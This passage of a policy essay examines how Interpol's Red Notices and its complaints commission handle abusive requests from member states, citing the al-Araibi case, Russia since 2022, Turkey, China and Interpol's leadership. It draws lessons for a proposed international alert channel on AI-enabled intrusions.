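The neutrality factor in Interpol's guide refers to the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents sank in New Zealand in 1985, killing a photographer. Police were investigating a bombing and a death, but a state turned out to be responsible, and Interpol stopped cooperating once the matter became one for France and New Zealand to negotiate.

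Interpol also refused a request for a former defence minister who had ordered a military operation in another country, and one for a former prime minister accused of fighting in a militia against the requesting country's forces. Interpol therefore tends not to handle cases about wars or attacks by secret services, although these can do more harm than the crimes it does handle. Police can still use it to share information about ordinary crimes, but countries need another way to deal with the most dangerous disputes.

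This would be a more serious problem for AI, because the victims of an intrusion may not know at first whether a foreign army is behind it. If the channel excluded anything military, a sender might hold back a warning until investigators had found out. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, police cooperated at first, and Interpol withdrew only after the dispute had moved to the two governments. An AI channel could avoid delays by following the same order, carrying the first technical warning regardless of who was responsible and leaving blame and compensation to diplomats.

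If only one part of a request breaks Interpol's human rights rules, such as discriminatory wording, Interpol can remove it and circulate the rest. A reviewer could likewise delete a sentence blaming a foreign government from an AI alert and keep the network addresses that a hospital needed to block. This wouldn't work for every alert, because the addresses themselves might point to a military base.

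### Interpol's defence

Interpol answers that it needs neutrality to do its work. Interpol (2011) called neutrality "paramount", and the 2024 guide argues that keeping out of political affairs lets it concentrate on police cooperation. Interpol can also reply that refusing a request only stops a country from using Interpol's own channels. Russia could still convict Browder and ask other governments directly for his extradition, and each could decide for itself whether the case was political.

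This answers part of the criticism, because Interpol can decide whether its network should carry a request without settling who is right. But Interpol still has to assess the requesting government's motives, and calling the decision neutral doesn't make that any easier.

Interpol also points to its published guide, which it updated in November 2024 with an explanation of how it applies human rights standards (Interpol, 2024). The stated aims are consistency and transparency, and the examples show that the outcome depends on more than what the charge is called.

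However, the examples don't name the countries, so outsiders can't check whether Interpol treats a powerful member and a weak one alike. In one case it accepted a diffusion about a former president's wife who led a political party, because nothing in the file linked the property charge to her politics. In another it refused Blue Notices for people close to a former president, citing their family ties and membership of opposition parties. There may be good reasons for the difference, but readers can't look for them without knowing which countries were involved. An AI channel could publish its refusals, naming the countries, after a fixed delay of perhaps a year. The technical details would be less sensitive by then, and other members could still compare how it had treated them.

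## A wrongful alert and its withdrawal: the arrest of Hakeem al-Araibi

Hakeem al-Araibi is a footballer who fled Bahrain in 2014 and later received protection as a refugee in Australia. In November 2018 Interpol published a Red Notice for him at Bahrain's request, although its own refugee policy should have prevented this. The decisive fact, his refugee status, was in an Australian visa file, whereas Browder's quarrel with Russia was public knowledge when Interpol considered that case. Thai authorities detained al-Araibi when he landed in Bangkok on his honeymoon. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand did not release him until 11 February 2019.

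### From the notice to the arrest

Bahrain wanted al-Araibi because a court there had convicted him over an arson attack on a police station. Bahrain requested the notice on the day he obtained his Thai tourist visa. According to The New Daily (2019), an official told an Australian Senate committee that the timing was an unusual coincidence.

The best evidence about the following weeks comes from that committee's hearing on 18 February 2019 and from the Australian government's own review, the Department of Home Affairs' *Unclassified report into the circumstances leading up to Mr al-Araibi's detention*.

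| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2018 | Al-Araibi gets his Thai visa, and Bahrain requests the Red Notice |
| 9 November | The notice reaches Australia's Interpol bureau |
| 22 November | Australian border officers add the notice to their alert list but don't tell the bureau that he has a protection visa |
| 27 November | He flies from Melbourne to Bangkok, where Thai authorities detain him |
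| 28 November | Two emails about his visa go to bureau officers who are off duty |
| About 30 November | The bureau learns of his status by another route, when Interpol is already acting to lift the notice |
| 11 February 2019 | Thailand releases him |

The Australian Federal Police run the country's NCB, but they had no access to visa records. They relied on the Australian Border Force, which entered about 600 Red Notices a month into its alert list. When an officer entered al-Araibi's notice on 22 November, the bureau should have received an email about his visa, but none was sent. The Department of Home Affairs concluded that Interpol would probably have rescinded the notice before he travelled if the bureau had received that email.

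Border officers missed another chance when he left Melbourne, because they did not refer his visa status to the bureau. Their training also did not require them to warn refugees with Red Notices that travel might be dangerous. After he left, Interpol could have made a difference only by cancelling the notice during his flight.

The next morning, after Bahrain claimed that he was travelling on false documents, the bureau asked the department for advice. The department's reply, which mentioned his protection visa, went to one officer's personal account, and a second email went to another officer's. Both officers were off duty for several days, so nobody read these urgent messages, even though Australia's bureau was connected to a network that runs day and night.

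This also explains a discrepancy in the evidence. *Australia police say they didn't know Bahraini soccer player was refugee*, a news article on the hearing, reports that the police commissioner, Andrew Colvin, said the Border Force told police about al-Araibi's status a day after his arrest. According to the department's review, the first emails were sent that day, but the bureau did not act on the information until two days later.

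Officials disagreed about what had gone wrong. Michael Outram, the head of the Border Force, blamed human error, according to SBS's *'Human error': Border bosses admit mistakes over Hakeem Al-Araibi*. Colvin called it a "failure of the system". The department's review found no systemic weakness, but it compared the department's computer systems to a "patch-work quilt" and said staff had to bridge the gaps by hand.

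Colvin's description fits the evidence better. Outram told the committee that human error "can, and will, continue to occur", as RNZ reported. A refugee's safety should not have depended on one officer remembering to send an email. Colvin's successor, Reece Kershaw, later apologized to al-Araibi and said he was working on the "lack of connectivity" between border systems and Interpol's database (SBS's *AFP boss apologises to Hakeem al-Araibi for his 'unfortunate detention'*).

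### What Thailand and Bahrain knew

Thailand had the Red Notice, as every member did. SBS's *AFP unaware of Hakeem's refugee status* reports that Thai authorities arrested al-Araibi after the Australian police alerted them to the notice.

According to the department's review, the bureau would not have notified the Bahraini authorities if it had known about al-Araibi's protection visa, which implies that it also notified Bahrain. If so, Australia helped Bahrain keep track of him even though he had fled that country and was under Australia's protection.

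Bahrain may not have needed the help. The review considers it possible that Bahrain already knew about the trip when it requested the notice, and that it separately asked Thailand to detain al-Araibi. The review does not establish how Bahrain could have known, what else it sent to Thailand, or when Thai officials learned that he was a refugee. It covers only Australian agencies, which had some interest in pointing out that he might have been arrested anyway.

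### The refugee policy

Interpol's Executive Committee approved a policy on refugees in June 2014, and Interpol announced it in 2015. According to the excerpts that Interpol released, the organization will generally not process a Red Notice or wanted-person diffusion if three conditions hold:

- someone has confirmed that the person is a refugee or asylum-seeker;
- the request comes from the country where the person fears persecution;
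- the host country did not grant refugee status on political grounds directed at the requesting country.

The last condition presumably stops a government from using asylum in its own dispute with the requesting country. If Interpol refuses a request under the policy, it can consider passing the information to the host country, which may then reconsider the person's status. If the host country revokes the status, Interpol may then allow the notice.

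Al-Araibi's refugee status was not "confirmed" to Interpol because nobody had told it that he had a protection visa and had fled Bahrain. Colvin said that Interpol issued the notice "in good faith". Interpol's reviewers look for signs that a person is a refugee before they publish a notice, but they can't search Australia's visa records, and the Australian police couldn't either.

The General Assembly had tried to improve this flow of information a year earlier. Interpol's *Resolution No. 9* (2017) urges members to set up regular communication between their asylum authorities and their NCBs, the link that failed in Australia. But much of the resolution is about stopping criminals from obtaining asylum. It urges members to inform Interpol systematically when they refuse someone asylum, notably because of a criminal background. It only encourages them to confirm to Interpol when they grant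 someone refugee status, subject to national law and confidentiality.

Some of this caution is justified. A central list of refugees would be dangerous if it leaked, because the governments they fled are also Interpol members. Before publishing a notice, Interpol could instead ask the country where the person probably lives whether they are a refugee. This would work only if Interpol knew which country to ask and the bureau there could get an answer from immigration officials.

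An AI alert could also be wrong because whoever reported the incident didn't know something that others did. A hospital might report that a foreign AI agent had broken into its network, unaware that the hospital's parent company had hired a security firm to test the network's defences with that agent. Reviewers who read only the hospital's report would find nothing wrong with it. They would need to ask the agent's operator, through the office in the operator's home country, whether it knew of an innocent explanation.

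### Why the withdrawal did not free him

Interpol withdrew the notice about three days after the arrest, but al-Araibi spent about ten more weeks in detention. The notice had helped get him arrested, but by then Bahrain was seeking his extradition from Thailand directly, and Interpol had no power to end those proceedings. Bahrain maintained its request until February. RNZ attributes his release to Thai officials' decision not to pursue the extradition case.

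The Department of Home Affairs thinks Thailand might have detained him at Bahrain's request even without the notice. That is possible, but the notice made the arrest look like a routine international police matter. Colvin told the committee that police had no reason to see the case as anything but "a very standard transactional matter" until they heard about the protection visa.

In other cases the problem is an outdated copy in a country's own files. The CCF's *Activity Report of the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files* for 2023 describes applicants who produce messages between bureaus that stayed in national files after Interpol had deleted the data. If someone reports being detained on the basis of Interpol's data, the CCF may ask the bureau in that country to check that its files are up to date. The CCF has no authority over those files and can't deal with requests to see them.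 An outdated copy can still lead to someone's arrest at a border after Interpol has deleted the notice, though nothing in the Australian review suggests that one kept al-Araibi in prison.

A false AI alert would be hard to recall for both reasons. After a warning about a company's AI agent, a hospital might block the agent's network addresses, a bank might cancel its contract with the company, and a regulator might open an investigation. Deleting the alert from a central database would not reverse any of these actions.

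Recipients could tie their software blocks to the alert's entry in the central database, so that the blocks would end when the sender cancelled the alert. The blocks would have to stay in place if the connection failed, or an attacker could remove them by cutting it. A person would have to reconsider any contracts or investigations affected by the alert. The central office should therefore ask recipients to report how they responded to an alert, so that it could later send each of them a correction explaining the mistake.

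### Who sits on the complaints commission

Al-Araibi's case depended on one fact that the authorities could easily verify. People with a less clear-cut objection usually have to take it to the CCF, which has seven part-time members. The General Assembly elects them for five years, and they can serve one more term of three years.

The Requests Chamber has five members and decides individual cases. In 2023 they were a chairperson with experience in international criminal law and specialists in police cooperation, data protection, human rights, and judicial or prosecutorial work. They came from the United States, Lebanon, Morocco, Britain and France. The other chamber supervises Interpol's use of personal data and advises on new projects.

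The whole CCF met in Lyon for four five-day sessions that year and generally decided 60 to 80 complaints at each. That is 12 to 16 a day, on top of its other business, so the members must rely heavily on files prepared by their permanent staff, who numbered 18 in 2023.

The current CCF members' terms end on 11 March 2027, and the General Assembly, meeting in Hong Kong, held elections for all seven seats. Padmini Singh, director of prosecution at India's Central Bureau of Investigation, won a seat with 83 of 131 votes, according to DT Next's *India's Padmini Singh elected to key Interpol oversight panel*. Her agency also houses India's NCB. CCF members serve in a personal capacity and withdraw from cases where they have a conflict of interest, so she should have no part in complaints about Indian notices. People challenging other governments' requests may still wonder how readily a serving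 prosecutor will side with them.

### How a complaint proceeds

Since 26 March 2026, all requests to the CCF for access, correction or deletion have had to go through an online portal (Reynolds, 2026, *CCF launches new online portal*). Applicants must provide a copy of an identity document and, if someone represents them, a signed power of attorney. A request for deletion must also include arguments for it.

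The CCF is supposed to decide within one month whether it can accept a request. From that point it has four months to answer a request for access and nine months to decide on deletion, though it can extend both periods.

The CCF first asks the General Secretariat whether Interpol has any data on the applicant. It then writes to the bureau that supplied the data to ask whether the criminal case is still open and to raise questions based on the applicant's arguments. It may also consult another country, such as one that has refused to extradite the applicant. The average complaint involves about 35 pieces of correspondence.

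While it considers a case, the CCF can order Interpol to block access to the data, and later to delete them if it finds that they break Interpol's rules. Its findings have been binding on Interpol since the CCF's current statute took effect in March 2017, a reform that PACE welcomed.

Like Interpol's own reviewers, the CCF doesn't judge guilt. McHenry and Kamara told the General Assembly that the CCF also can't determine whether either side's account of the facts is true (*Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*, 2025). An applicant who claims that the police fabricated the evidence therefore won't get a ruling on that claim.

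Refugees can also send the CCF information before a notice exists, to prevent one from being issued. The CCF calls this a pre-emptive request. Al-Araibi could in principle have made one before his honeymoon, but he would have had to know that the procedure existed and suspect that Bahrain was about to act.

### Complaints, deletions and delays

In 2024, the CCF received more admissible requests and closed more cases than ever before, but its backlog was still very large. The 2024 figures on lateness and the 2023 number of requests in this table come from Red Notice Law Journal (2026), a specialist legal blog that summarizes the CCF's annual report.

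| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible requests received | 2,470 | 2,586 |
| Requests closed | 2,238 | 2,717 |
| Deletion cases in which the CCF found that data broke the rules | 68% | 60% |
| Access requests that took more than four months | about 30% | 70% |
| Deletion requests that took more than nine months | about 15% | 30% |

The 60% does not mean that most Interpol notices are improper, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain and the CCF examines only a small part of Interpol's data. In 2023 it ruled on 500 deletion cases and found violations in 342. In 73 of these, the requesting country's bureau had not cooperated at all, in which case the CCF usually orders deletion without examining the applicant's arguments. Interpol or the requesting country deleted the data in another 138 cases before the CCF reached a decision.

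Governments have been winning more often. *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF* (Bromund, 2026) reports that the share of data that complied with the rules rose from 26% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. McHenry attributes the latest increases partly to fewer bureaus ignoring the CCF's questions. In the harder cases that the members decided in session in 2024, governments won 65% of the time. The falling deletion rate is therefore weak evidence that governments have started to send better requests, since some of them may only have started answering the CCF's questions.

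Delays roughly doubled in a year. In 2023, deletion requests that missed the deadline took 12 to 15 months on average. McHenry expected even worse delays in 2025, because the number of cases was still rising and the CCF needed time to hire staff. She hoped for improvement in 2026.

### The criticisms and the CCF's answers

The European Criminal Bar Association, an organization of defence lawyers, complains in *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) that the CCF rarely tells applicants about delays or explains them. Applicants can't plan travel or business in the meantime. The association also suspects that unclear deadlines let a government answer slowly to keep an improper notice in force longer.

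The CCF admits the delays and blames them mainly on its workload. It also blames the General Secretariat, which in 2024 sometimes took up to six months to say whether it had any data on an applicant, longer than the four months the CCF had to handle an access request. McHenry said in November 2025 that the Secretariat was now replying promptly, and at the same session the General Assembly adopted a 45-day limit for these replies. According to Kingsley Napley, the Assembly had already agreed to raise the CCF's budget from €2.5 million in 2024 to €4 million in 2025.

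Another change from that session could cause delays. If the General Secretariat is already checking whether the data comply with Interpol's rules, the CCF must now wait for it to finish before acting on the request. Bromund and colleagues point out that this check has no firm deadline, and they imagine someone in prison, days from extradition, because of an old Red Notice that nobody has properly reviewed. If the CCF reads the new rule strictly, it might be unable to block the notice in time. It could read the rule less strictly, because its statute still allows it to take provisional measures "at any time".

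Applicants also usually see the requesting bureau's answers only as a summary in the final decision, even when the bureau has not asked for secrecy. By then they can respond only by applying to have the decision revised. The ECBA proposes that the CCF send applicants the answers earlier and give them about 30 days to reply. This seems hard to argue against when the applicant will eventually see the information anyway. It might also save time if, as the ECBA believes, late disclosure leads to many applications for revision.

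Information that a bureau wants to keep secret is a harder problem. Bureaus restricted information in about 60% of cases in 2023, and applicants did so in about 20%. McHenry defends the practice because police work sometimes requires secrecy, but she concedes that the parties often don't understand how much justification the CCF needs. The CCF can count an unexplained restriction against a government, and has acknowledged that secrecy can be a reason to delete data when a bureau also fails to answer its questions properly. The CCF's own decisions are confidential too, although it publishes some without names (Interpol's *CCF sessions and decisions*).

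This puts a heavy burden on the applicant, who has to discover the notice, collect the documents and argue against a case they can only partly see. The rule on bureaus that don't respond eases the burden somewhat, because a government that doesn't defend its request usually loses. But a government that does respond can be vague about the details.

Interpol has its own reason to fix these problems. It is immune from lawsuits in national courts, but those courts may be less willing to respect that immunity if Interpol doesn't offer people another effective remedy. A former head of the CCF warned the General Assembly of this in 2016. An international body that distributed AI alerts would probably want similar immunity, and would then have the same reason to offer an effective remedy.

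### How much checking there was time for

Interpol's network delivered al-Araibi's notice to Australia within about a day. Australian agencies then had it for 18 days, and one of them knew he was a refugee. Interpol withdrew the notice about three days after he was detained, but he was held for 76 days in all. If he had complained to the CCF on the day of his arrest and it had accepted the complaint at once, its deadline for a decision would have been in late August 2019, more than six months after his release.

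A short delay before publication would have done little harm, since al-Araibi had left Bahrain four years earlier. Urgency alone can't justify skipping a check, because a government pursuing a refugee would be in as much of a hurry as one with a sound request. Bahrain might have replied that his holiday was a rare chance to catch him, but that would have been a reason to hurry only if its request had been sound.

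Waiting alone would not have revealed the visa, though. Interpol could have held the notice in Lyon for two weeks and still not have known about it unless someone had asked Australia. The check required only one question to the right office, and a properly staffed bureau with access to the visa records could have answered it in minutes.

Withdrawing an alert too quickly is also risky. In 2023 and 2024 the CCF dealt with an international scheme that used fraudulent documents to get Red Notices deleted. If it had accepted every plausible document without checking, criminals could have paid to have their notices deleted. Blocking a notice temporarily is a sensible compromise, because Interpol can restore it if the documents turn out to be false.

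Hiding a disputed AI alert would leave other hospitals exposed if the warning was right. Keeping the alert visible, marking it as disputed within the hour and attaching the company's reply would be better.

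## Repeated abuse by member states: Russia since 2022, and others

Interpol's reviewers and its complaints body, the CCF, judge requests one at a time. A government that loses a case can send another request, as Russia did with William Browder. To stop a pattern of abusive requests, Interpol has to act against the national bureau that sends them.

### What Interpol can do to a bureau

If a bureau keeps breaking the rules, Interpol can impose what its data rules call corrective measures (summarized in Bromund, 2026, *GYH Authors Assess Transparency of INTERPOLs Corrective Measures*). The General Secretariat can supervise the bureau more closely or temporarily suspend its right to process data. In serious cases, Interpol can go further with the Executive Committee's approval, for example by cutting off the bureau's access to its systems.

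None of these measures ends a country's membership, so a country under the heaviest restrictions would presumably keep its seat and vote in the General Assembly.

Interpol rarely names the countries under these measures. Even Ben Keith, who challenges Red Notices professionally, did not know in March 2025 whether there were two, three or five, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), a British parliamentary transcript that the speakers had not yet checked. An internal memo cited in Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* put the number at six in April 2025, including Russia, Belarus and Syria. At the March hearing, an MP said that Syria had already spent nine years under such measures, so even long supervision may not solve the problem.

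### The calls to suspend Russia in 2022

On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, British Home Secretary Priti Patel said that she and her counterparts from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had asked Interpol to suspend Russia's membership and its access to Interpol's systems (The Kyiv Independent, *UK continues to lead effort to suspend Russia from Interpol*, 2022).

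Interpol refused, but four days later it announced extra checks. According to Interpol's *Ukraine* (2022), the Moscow bureau could no longer send diffusions directly to other countries and had to submit them to the General Secretariat, which would forward only those that complied with the rules. Red Notices already went through such a review, so Moscow could no longer send either kind of request to foreign police before the General Secretariat had checked it. In June, Interpol extended the checks to messages from Russian police, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*.

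Interpol gave several reasons for keeping Russia connected. Its Constitution does not provide for suspending or excluding a member, and its mandate does not include punishing one. It argued that cutting off any country would help criminals avoid capture, and said that police leaders from around the world had asked it to keep cooperating with Russia. Other members had made nearly 60,000 checks against Russian data since the start of the year. Interpol also pointed out that it exists partly to connect countries that have no diplomatic relations.

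The constitutional argument applies to only half of what the five governments wanted. Interpol may have been unable to suspend Russia's membership, but it chose to keep Russia connected, because its data rules allow it to suspend a bureau's access if the Executive Committee agrees.

The 60,000 checks are also weaker evidence than they look. Interpol's databases were handling nearly 9,000 checks a minute, or about 13 million a day, so checks against Russian data were a tiny share of the total. Not every check produces a match. A few matches could still have stopped dangerous people, but Interpol didn't say how many there were.

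Ukraine's bureau had disconnected from the network by then, so it could no longer monitor messages. Interpol mentioned this when it explained the extra checks, but did not say why Ukraine had disconnected. In a war, a country may also leave an AI alert channel that it shares with its attacker just when it most needs warnings, so the central office should have another secure way to reach it.

### What the leaked complaints show

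On 26 January 2026, the BBC and Disclose, a French investigative outlet, published findings from thousands of internal files that an Interpol whistleblower had given them. The files include complaints to the CCF, messages between bureaus, and internal reports from 2024 and 2025.

Over roughly a decade, about 700 people wanted by Russia complained to the CCF, and at least 400 of them got a Red Notice or diffusion removed. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet summarizing the BBC's findings, reports that both figures are the highest for any country. Turkey came second with about a third as many complaints, according to Holod (2026), another Russian outlet.

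These figures show that hundreds of Russian requests entered Interpol's system and then failed closer review. Like the CCF's overall figures, they don't show what share of all requests are abusive. The data are incomplete, and the ranking covers only complaints that name the requesting country. Because the figures start well before 2022, they can't show whether the extra checks worked.

The 2024 figures are more useful for that. Disclose counts 194 Russian cases at the CCF that year, and nearly half of them broke Interpol's rules. One of its articles describes the 194 as complaints received and the other as files reviewed, which may not be the same thing.

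In the same year, at least 322 complainants from all countries had their files removed. If about 97 of them were wanted by Russia, Russia accounted for roughly 30% of the removals. It had only about 6% of the Red Notices in circulation (4,817 of 86,000). This comparison is rough because the complaints also cover diffusions and the totals may come from different dates. Russian exiles in Europe may also find specialist lawyers more easily than people from poorer countries. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that Russia's requests are worse than average.

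The number of notices alone would not support that conclusion. Peru had 4,457 active Red Notices in September 2024, almost as many as Russia, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026), but witnesses did not name it to the British committee. Tajikistan, with only about ten million people, had 3,493, around ten times as many per head as Russia. Disclose reports that the Tajik government uses bogus terrorism charges to track down dissidents.

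The leak also shows that Russia's share of Red Notices is often exaggerated. Rhys Davies, who works with Keith on Interpol cases, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Russia had historically issued about 40% or 45% of all Red Notices. He may have been thinking of the notices on Interpol's public website, which make up less than 10% of the total.

### Why nine in ten Russian requests pass

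In 2024, about 90% of Russia's requests passed Interpol's first check despite the extra supervision, according to internal reports described by Meduza. This doesn't prove that the check failed, because Russia also files requests for suspects in ordinary crimes such as murder and drug trafficking. Davies put the refusal rate for Red Notice requests from all countries at about 6%, so Russia's requests seem to be refused somewhat more often than average, if the two figures measure the same thing.

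The high pass rate is still hard to reconcile with the CCF's rejection of about half of the Russian requests that people challenged. The most likely explanation is that reviewers catch the blatant cases and miss the disguised ones. Between January and April 2024, Interpol blocked 14 Russian requests, according to Disclose. Seven of them were obviously political, because they targeted judges of the International Criminal Court and its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for President Putin.

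Igor Pestrikov's case was less obvious. He was a major shareholder in a Russian magnesium producer that the state wanted to nationalize. He says he resisted pressure to sell only to the Russian market because he didn't want the metal used in military equipment. In June 2022 the authorities accused him of helping to misappropriate funds, and he fled to France. Russia then sought his arrest through a diffusion. The extra checks had begun in March, so either the General Secretariat approved the diffusion or Russia found a way around the checks.

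Pestrikov told the BBC that he couldn't rent a flat and that his bank accounts were blocked. The CCF removed the diffusion in April 2024, after seven months. It found the case mostly political and described Russia's information as "formulaic".

The reviewers could have noticed the formulaic wording without knowing anything about magnesium or Pestrikov's quarrel with the state. Interpol could refuse any request from a bureau under supervision that doesn't explain what the person allegedly did, and consider motive later. An AI channel could likewise refuse vague alerts from a government that has sent false ones before.

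In the 2026 opinion article *How Russia games Interpol to target Ukrainians*, Davies wants Interpol to review every active Russian Red Notice, including unchallenged ones. This would protect people who can't afford a lawyer, but Russia also had 5,240 active wanted-person diffusions, and the CCF already has a large backlog. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred would be much quicker and would show how common abuse is. An AI channel could audit a sample of each member's alerts every year.

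### Requests by message

A bureau can still write to other bureaus about a person after Interpol refuses to issue a notice. In one leaked message, Moscow told police in Abu Dhabi that it still needed help locating a suspect even though Interpol had rejected its request for a Red Notice. According to Holod, the BBC noted that Interpol's guidance is that members should not use the system this way. The message doesn't show whether Abu Dhabi helped.

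The Turkish bureau answered Moscow with detailed information about Lyubov Sobol, an ally of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Gleb Karakulov, a defector from Putin's security service. Holod and Meduza attribute these replies to Interpol itself, but Disclose, which worked from the files, attributes them to the bureau in Ankara. The exchange about Karakulov took place while Moscow was under corrective measures.

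In February 2023 Moscow also asked the Armenian and German bureaus for any useful information about Armen Aramyan. It told them that he had been charged with involving minors in dangerous activities, but didn't mention that he was a journalist who had covered student protests in support of Navalny. Aramyan told the BBC that he didn't think Russia expected Germany to hand over his address, but that even small pieces of information would be valuable to Moscow. It is unclear whether the message reached its recipients.

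The strongest evidence of continued abuse comes from Interpol's own staff. In January 2025, the department in charge of corrective measures wrote of "flagrant violations" by Russia. These included messages about notices that Interpol had already found improper and about people who had criticized the Russian authorities or the war.

Messages are harder to correct than notices, because Interpol can't make the Russian police forget where someone lives.

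### How far Interpol eased the controls

According to the BBC's whistleblower, Interpol quietly dropped some of the extra measures against Russia after internal discussions in 2024 and 2025, though it is unclear how many. One Disclose article reports that Interpol "lifted" the measures, while another reports that it "eased" them. "Eased" seems more accurate, because Meduza's account of the BBC investigation and Davies's article both describe a partial change.

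The change probably came after April 2025. Media Center Ukraine (2025) reported that in January of that year Vitalii Kasap, head of international cooperation in Ukraine's national police, was still saying that headquarters reviewed all requests from Moscow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Interpol stops Moscow from sending diffusions directly |
| June 2022 | Interpol extends the checks to messages |
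| January 2025 | Ukrainian police say that the checks continue, and Interpol staff record "flagrant violations" |
| April 2025 | Russia is one of six countries under corrective measures |
| January 2026 | The BBC and Disclose report that Interpol has eased the measures |

Interpol told the BBC that it follows its Constitution and does not put police cooperation ahead of preventing abuse. It also said that some of the allegations probably came from a misunderstanding of how its systems work. Disclose received no answer to its questions about Russia's abuse.

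Interpol's reply has some merit. Turkish police decided to answer Moscow's questions, and the General Secretariat blocked the requests against the judges. But a misunderstanding can't explain the January 2025 memo, because Interpol staff wrote it.

In a statement, Amnesty International USA told Interpol to "clean up its act". A month after the leak, a speaker in a House of Lords debate asked the British government what it was doing at Interpol to stop the abuse of Red Notices, according to Parallel Parliament's *Transnational Repression in the UK (JCHR Report) Debate* (2026).

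The General Assembly could have taken up the matter in Hong Kong that winter. *INTERPOL assembly closes in HK* mentions neither Russia nor the misuse of notices, and the main resolutions it lists concern fugitives, standards for national bureaus, child victims and AI-enabled crime. Delegates may have discussed both subjects in private, and the revised bureau standards could contain something relevant. But nearly a year after the leak, the public still had no official account of which controls on Moscow remained.

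### China and Turkey

The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report, *Transnational repression in the UK*, on 30 July 2025. EIN's *Limited awareness of Red Notice abuse poses serious risks* reproduces the report's chapter on Interpol. Witnesses told the committee that China, Russia and Turkey were the worst abusers of notices, and also named 13 other countries, including India, the United Arab Emirates and Ukraine.

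According to the report, Russia usually uses notices to get a foreign court to extradite someone, while China uses them to find out where the person is and then threatens their relatives at home until they return. A foreign court can't prevent this by refusing extradition, because China already knows where the person is.

Davies also said that China is better than Russia at disguising political cases. It often accuses business people of fraud, corruption or running gambling businesses, which may be legal in the countries where they operate.

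According to the committee, Turkey has falsely reported its critics' passports to Interpol's database as stolen, which reportedly lets it avoid extradition courts. Keith told the hearing that when a traveller lands in another country, the border police see the listing and put the traveller on a plane to Turkey. He said the targets were mainly Kurds and people accused of links to the Gülen movement, a religious movement that Turkey treats as a terrorist organization. He had seen "quite a few" such cases in eastern Europe, and in most of them lawyers got the person sent back to the country they had flown from.

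The evidence for this is credible but narrow. The committee relied heavily on Davies and Keith, who work largely on the same cases. Davies also advised the BBC on its investigation, so his testimony and the press coverage are not fully independent of each other.

The leaked files partly support them. In a January 2025 memo, the General Secretariat described Turkey's requests as a continuing "challenge" and noted that a higher percentage of them broke the rules than for most countries, according to Disclose. Turkey was nevertheless not under corrective measures. The committee accused Interpol's secretariat of refusing to admit there was a problem, but its staff had admitted it in private.

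The files also show that Belarus used a similar trick. In August 2024, police at the border between Albania and Greece arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, and seized her car, because Belarus had reported it to Interpol as stolen. Nearly two months after the trick came to light, Interpol removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its database.

Belarus was already under enhanced supervision, but its database entries got less scrutiny than its Red Notices. An AI channel with a shared list of dangerous network addresses could be abused in the same way. A government could add the server of an exiled newspaper to the list, and other countries' networks might block it automatically before anyone reviewed the entry. Each entry would need a reason that recipients could check, and the owner of the address would need a quick way to object.

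Democracies sometimes misuse Interpol too. Japan obtained a Red Notice for the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson in 2012. Interpol acknowledged the political elements of the case only in 2025, after Watson had spent five months in prison in Greenland. Any penalty for abuse should therefore depend on what a country's bureau has done, whether or not the country is a democracy.

### Who leads and pays for Interpol

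Interpol's president chairs the Executive Committee, which approves the most serious measures against a bureau. Governments therefore have a reason to want one of their own officials as president, but a president's home government can also have power over them.

In 2018 China detained Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, a Chinese deputy minister, during a trip home. Interpol soon received his resignation. China charged him with corruption, and a court sentenced him to about 13 years in prison. Whether or not he was guilty, Interpol could do little when one member state removed its highest elected official. Officials of an AI alert body would run the same risk when they traveled home.

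A South Korean completed Meng's term as president, and in 2021 the General Assembly elected Ahmed Naser al-Raisi, a general from the United Arab Emirates. British citizens had accused al-Raisi of involvement in torture, which the Emirati government denies. The Emirates had promised Interpol about 50 million euros.

Davies told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the donation was roughly a third of Interpol's annual budget and was given "just before" the election. This makes the link look closer than it was, because the pledge is usually dated to 2017, four years before the vote. Davies also said the money was spread over three or four years, which makes it about 8% to 11% of the budget each year. That is still a lot from one country, and would give any organization a reason to avoid offending the donor.

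It is harder to show that al-Raisi changed how Interpol treated abusive requests. The Secretary General runs the organization day to day, and Davies compared the president to a non-executive chairman who sets the tone. The Executive Committee endorsed the extra checks on Russia in March 2022, when al-Raisi was president. Interpol also seems to have eased those checks while he was in office, but the published findings do not link him to that decision.

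Keith was more concerned about the officers governments lend to Interpol, because their first loyalty is probably to their own country. Britain has lent two people to the task force that reviews notices, and a Home Office official called this an effective way to make sure Interpol follows its rules. A less scrupulous government could use the same arrangement to protect its own requests. An AI alert body would also depend on borrowed experts, and should keep them from working on alerts that involve their own country or its companies.

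People can also use influence inside Interpol to get valid notices deleted. Disclose's *Moldovan affair* alleges that a corruption network centred on Moldova's bureau and a former chairperson of the CCF had Red Notices removed for at least 28 suspected criminals.

By the time of the Hong Kong assembly, Lucas Philippe of France had succeeded al-Raisi as president, so the dispute had moved from the president to the venue. Hong Kong's police, who hosted the assembly, have offered rewards for the capture of exiled activists. The chair of the British committee mentioned a young woman in Britain with a reward equivalent to £100,000 for her capture. The head of Beijing's national security office in the city attended the closing ceremony.

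Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza called China a strategic partner and Hong Kong an ideal place for the meeting, according to The Standard's *Cross-border cooperation in focus as Interpol kicks off in Hong Kong* (2026). At the same ceremony, China's minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, offered to train 10,000 police officers from developing countries over three years.

Two years earlier, Wang had met al-Raisi in Lyon. According to 24 Chasa (2024), a Bulgarian newspaper that relied on Chinese state radio, al-Raisi thanked China for its support and affirmed Interpol's commitment to the "one China" principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Chinese state media have a reason to emphasize such a promise, but the promise is consistent with Taiwan's continued exclusion from Interpol.

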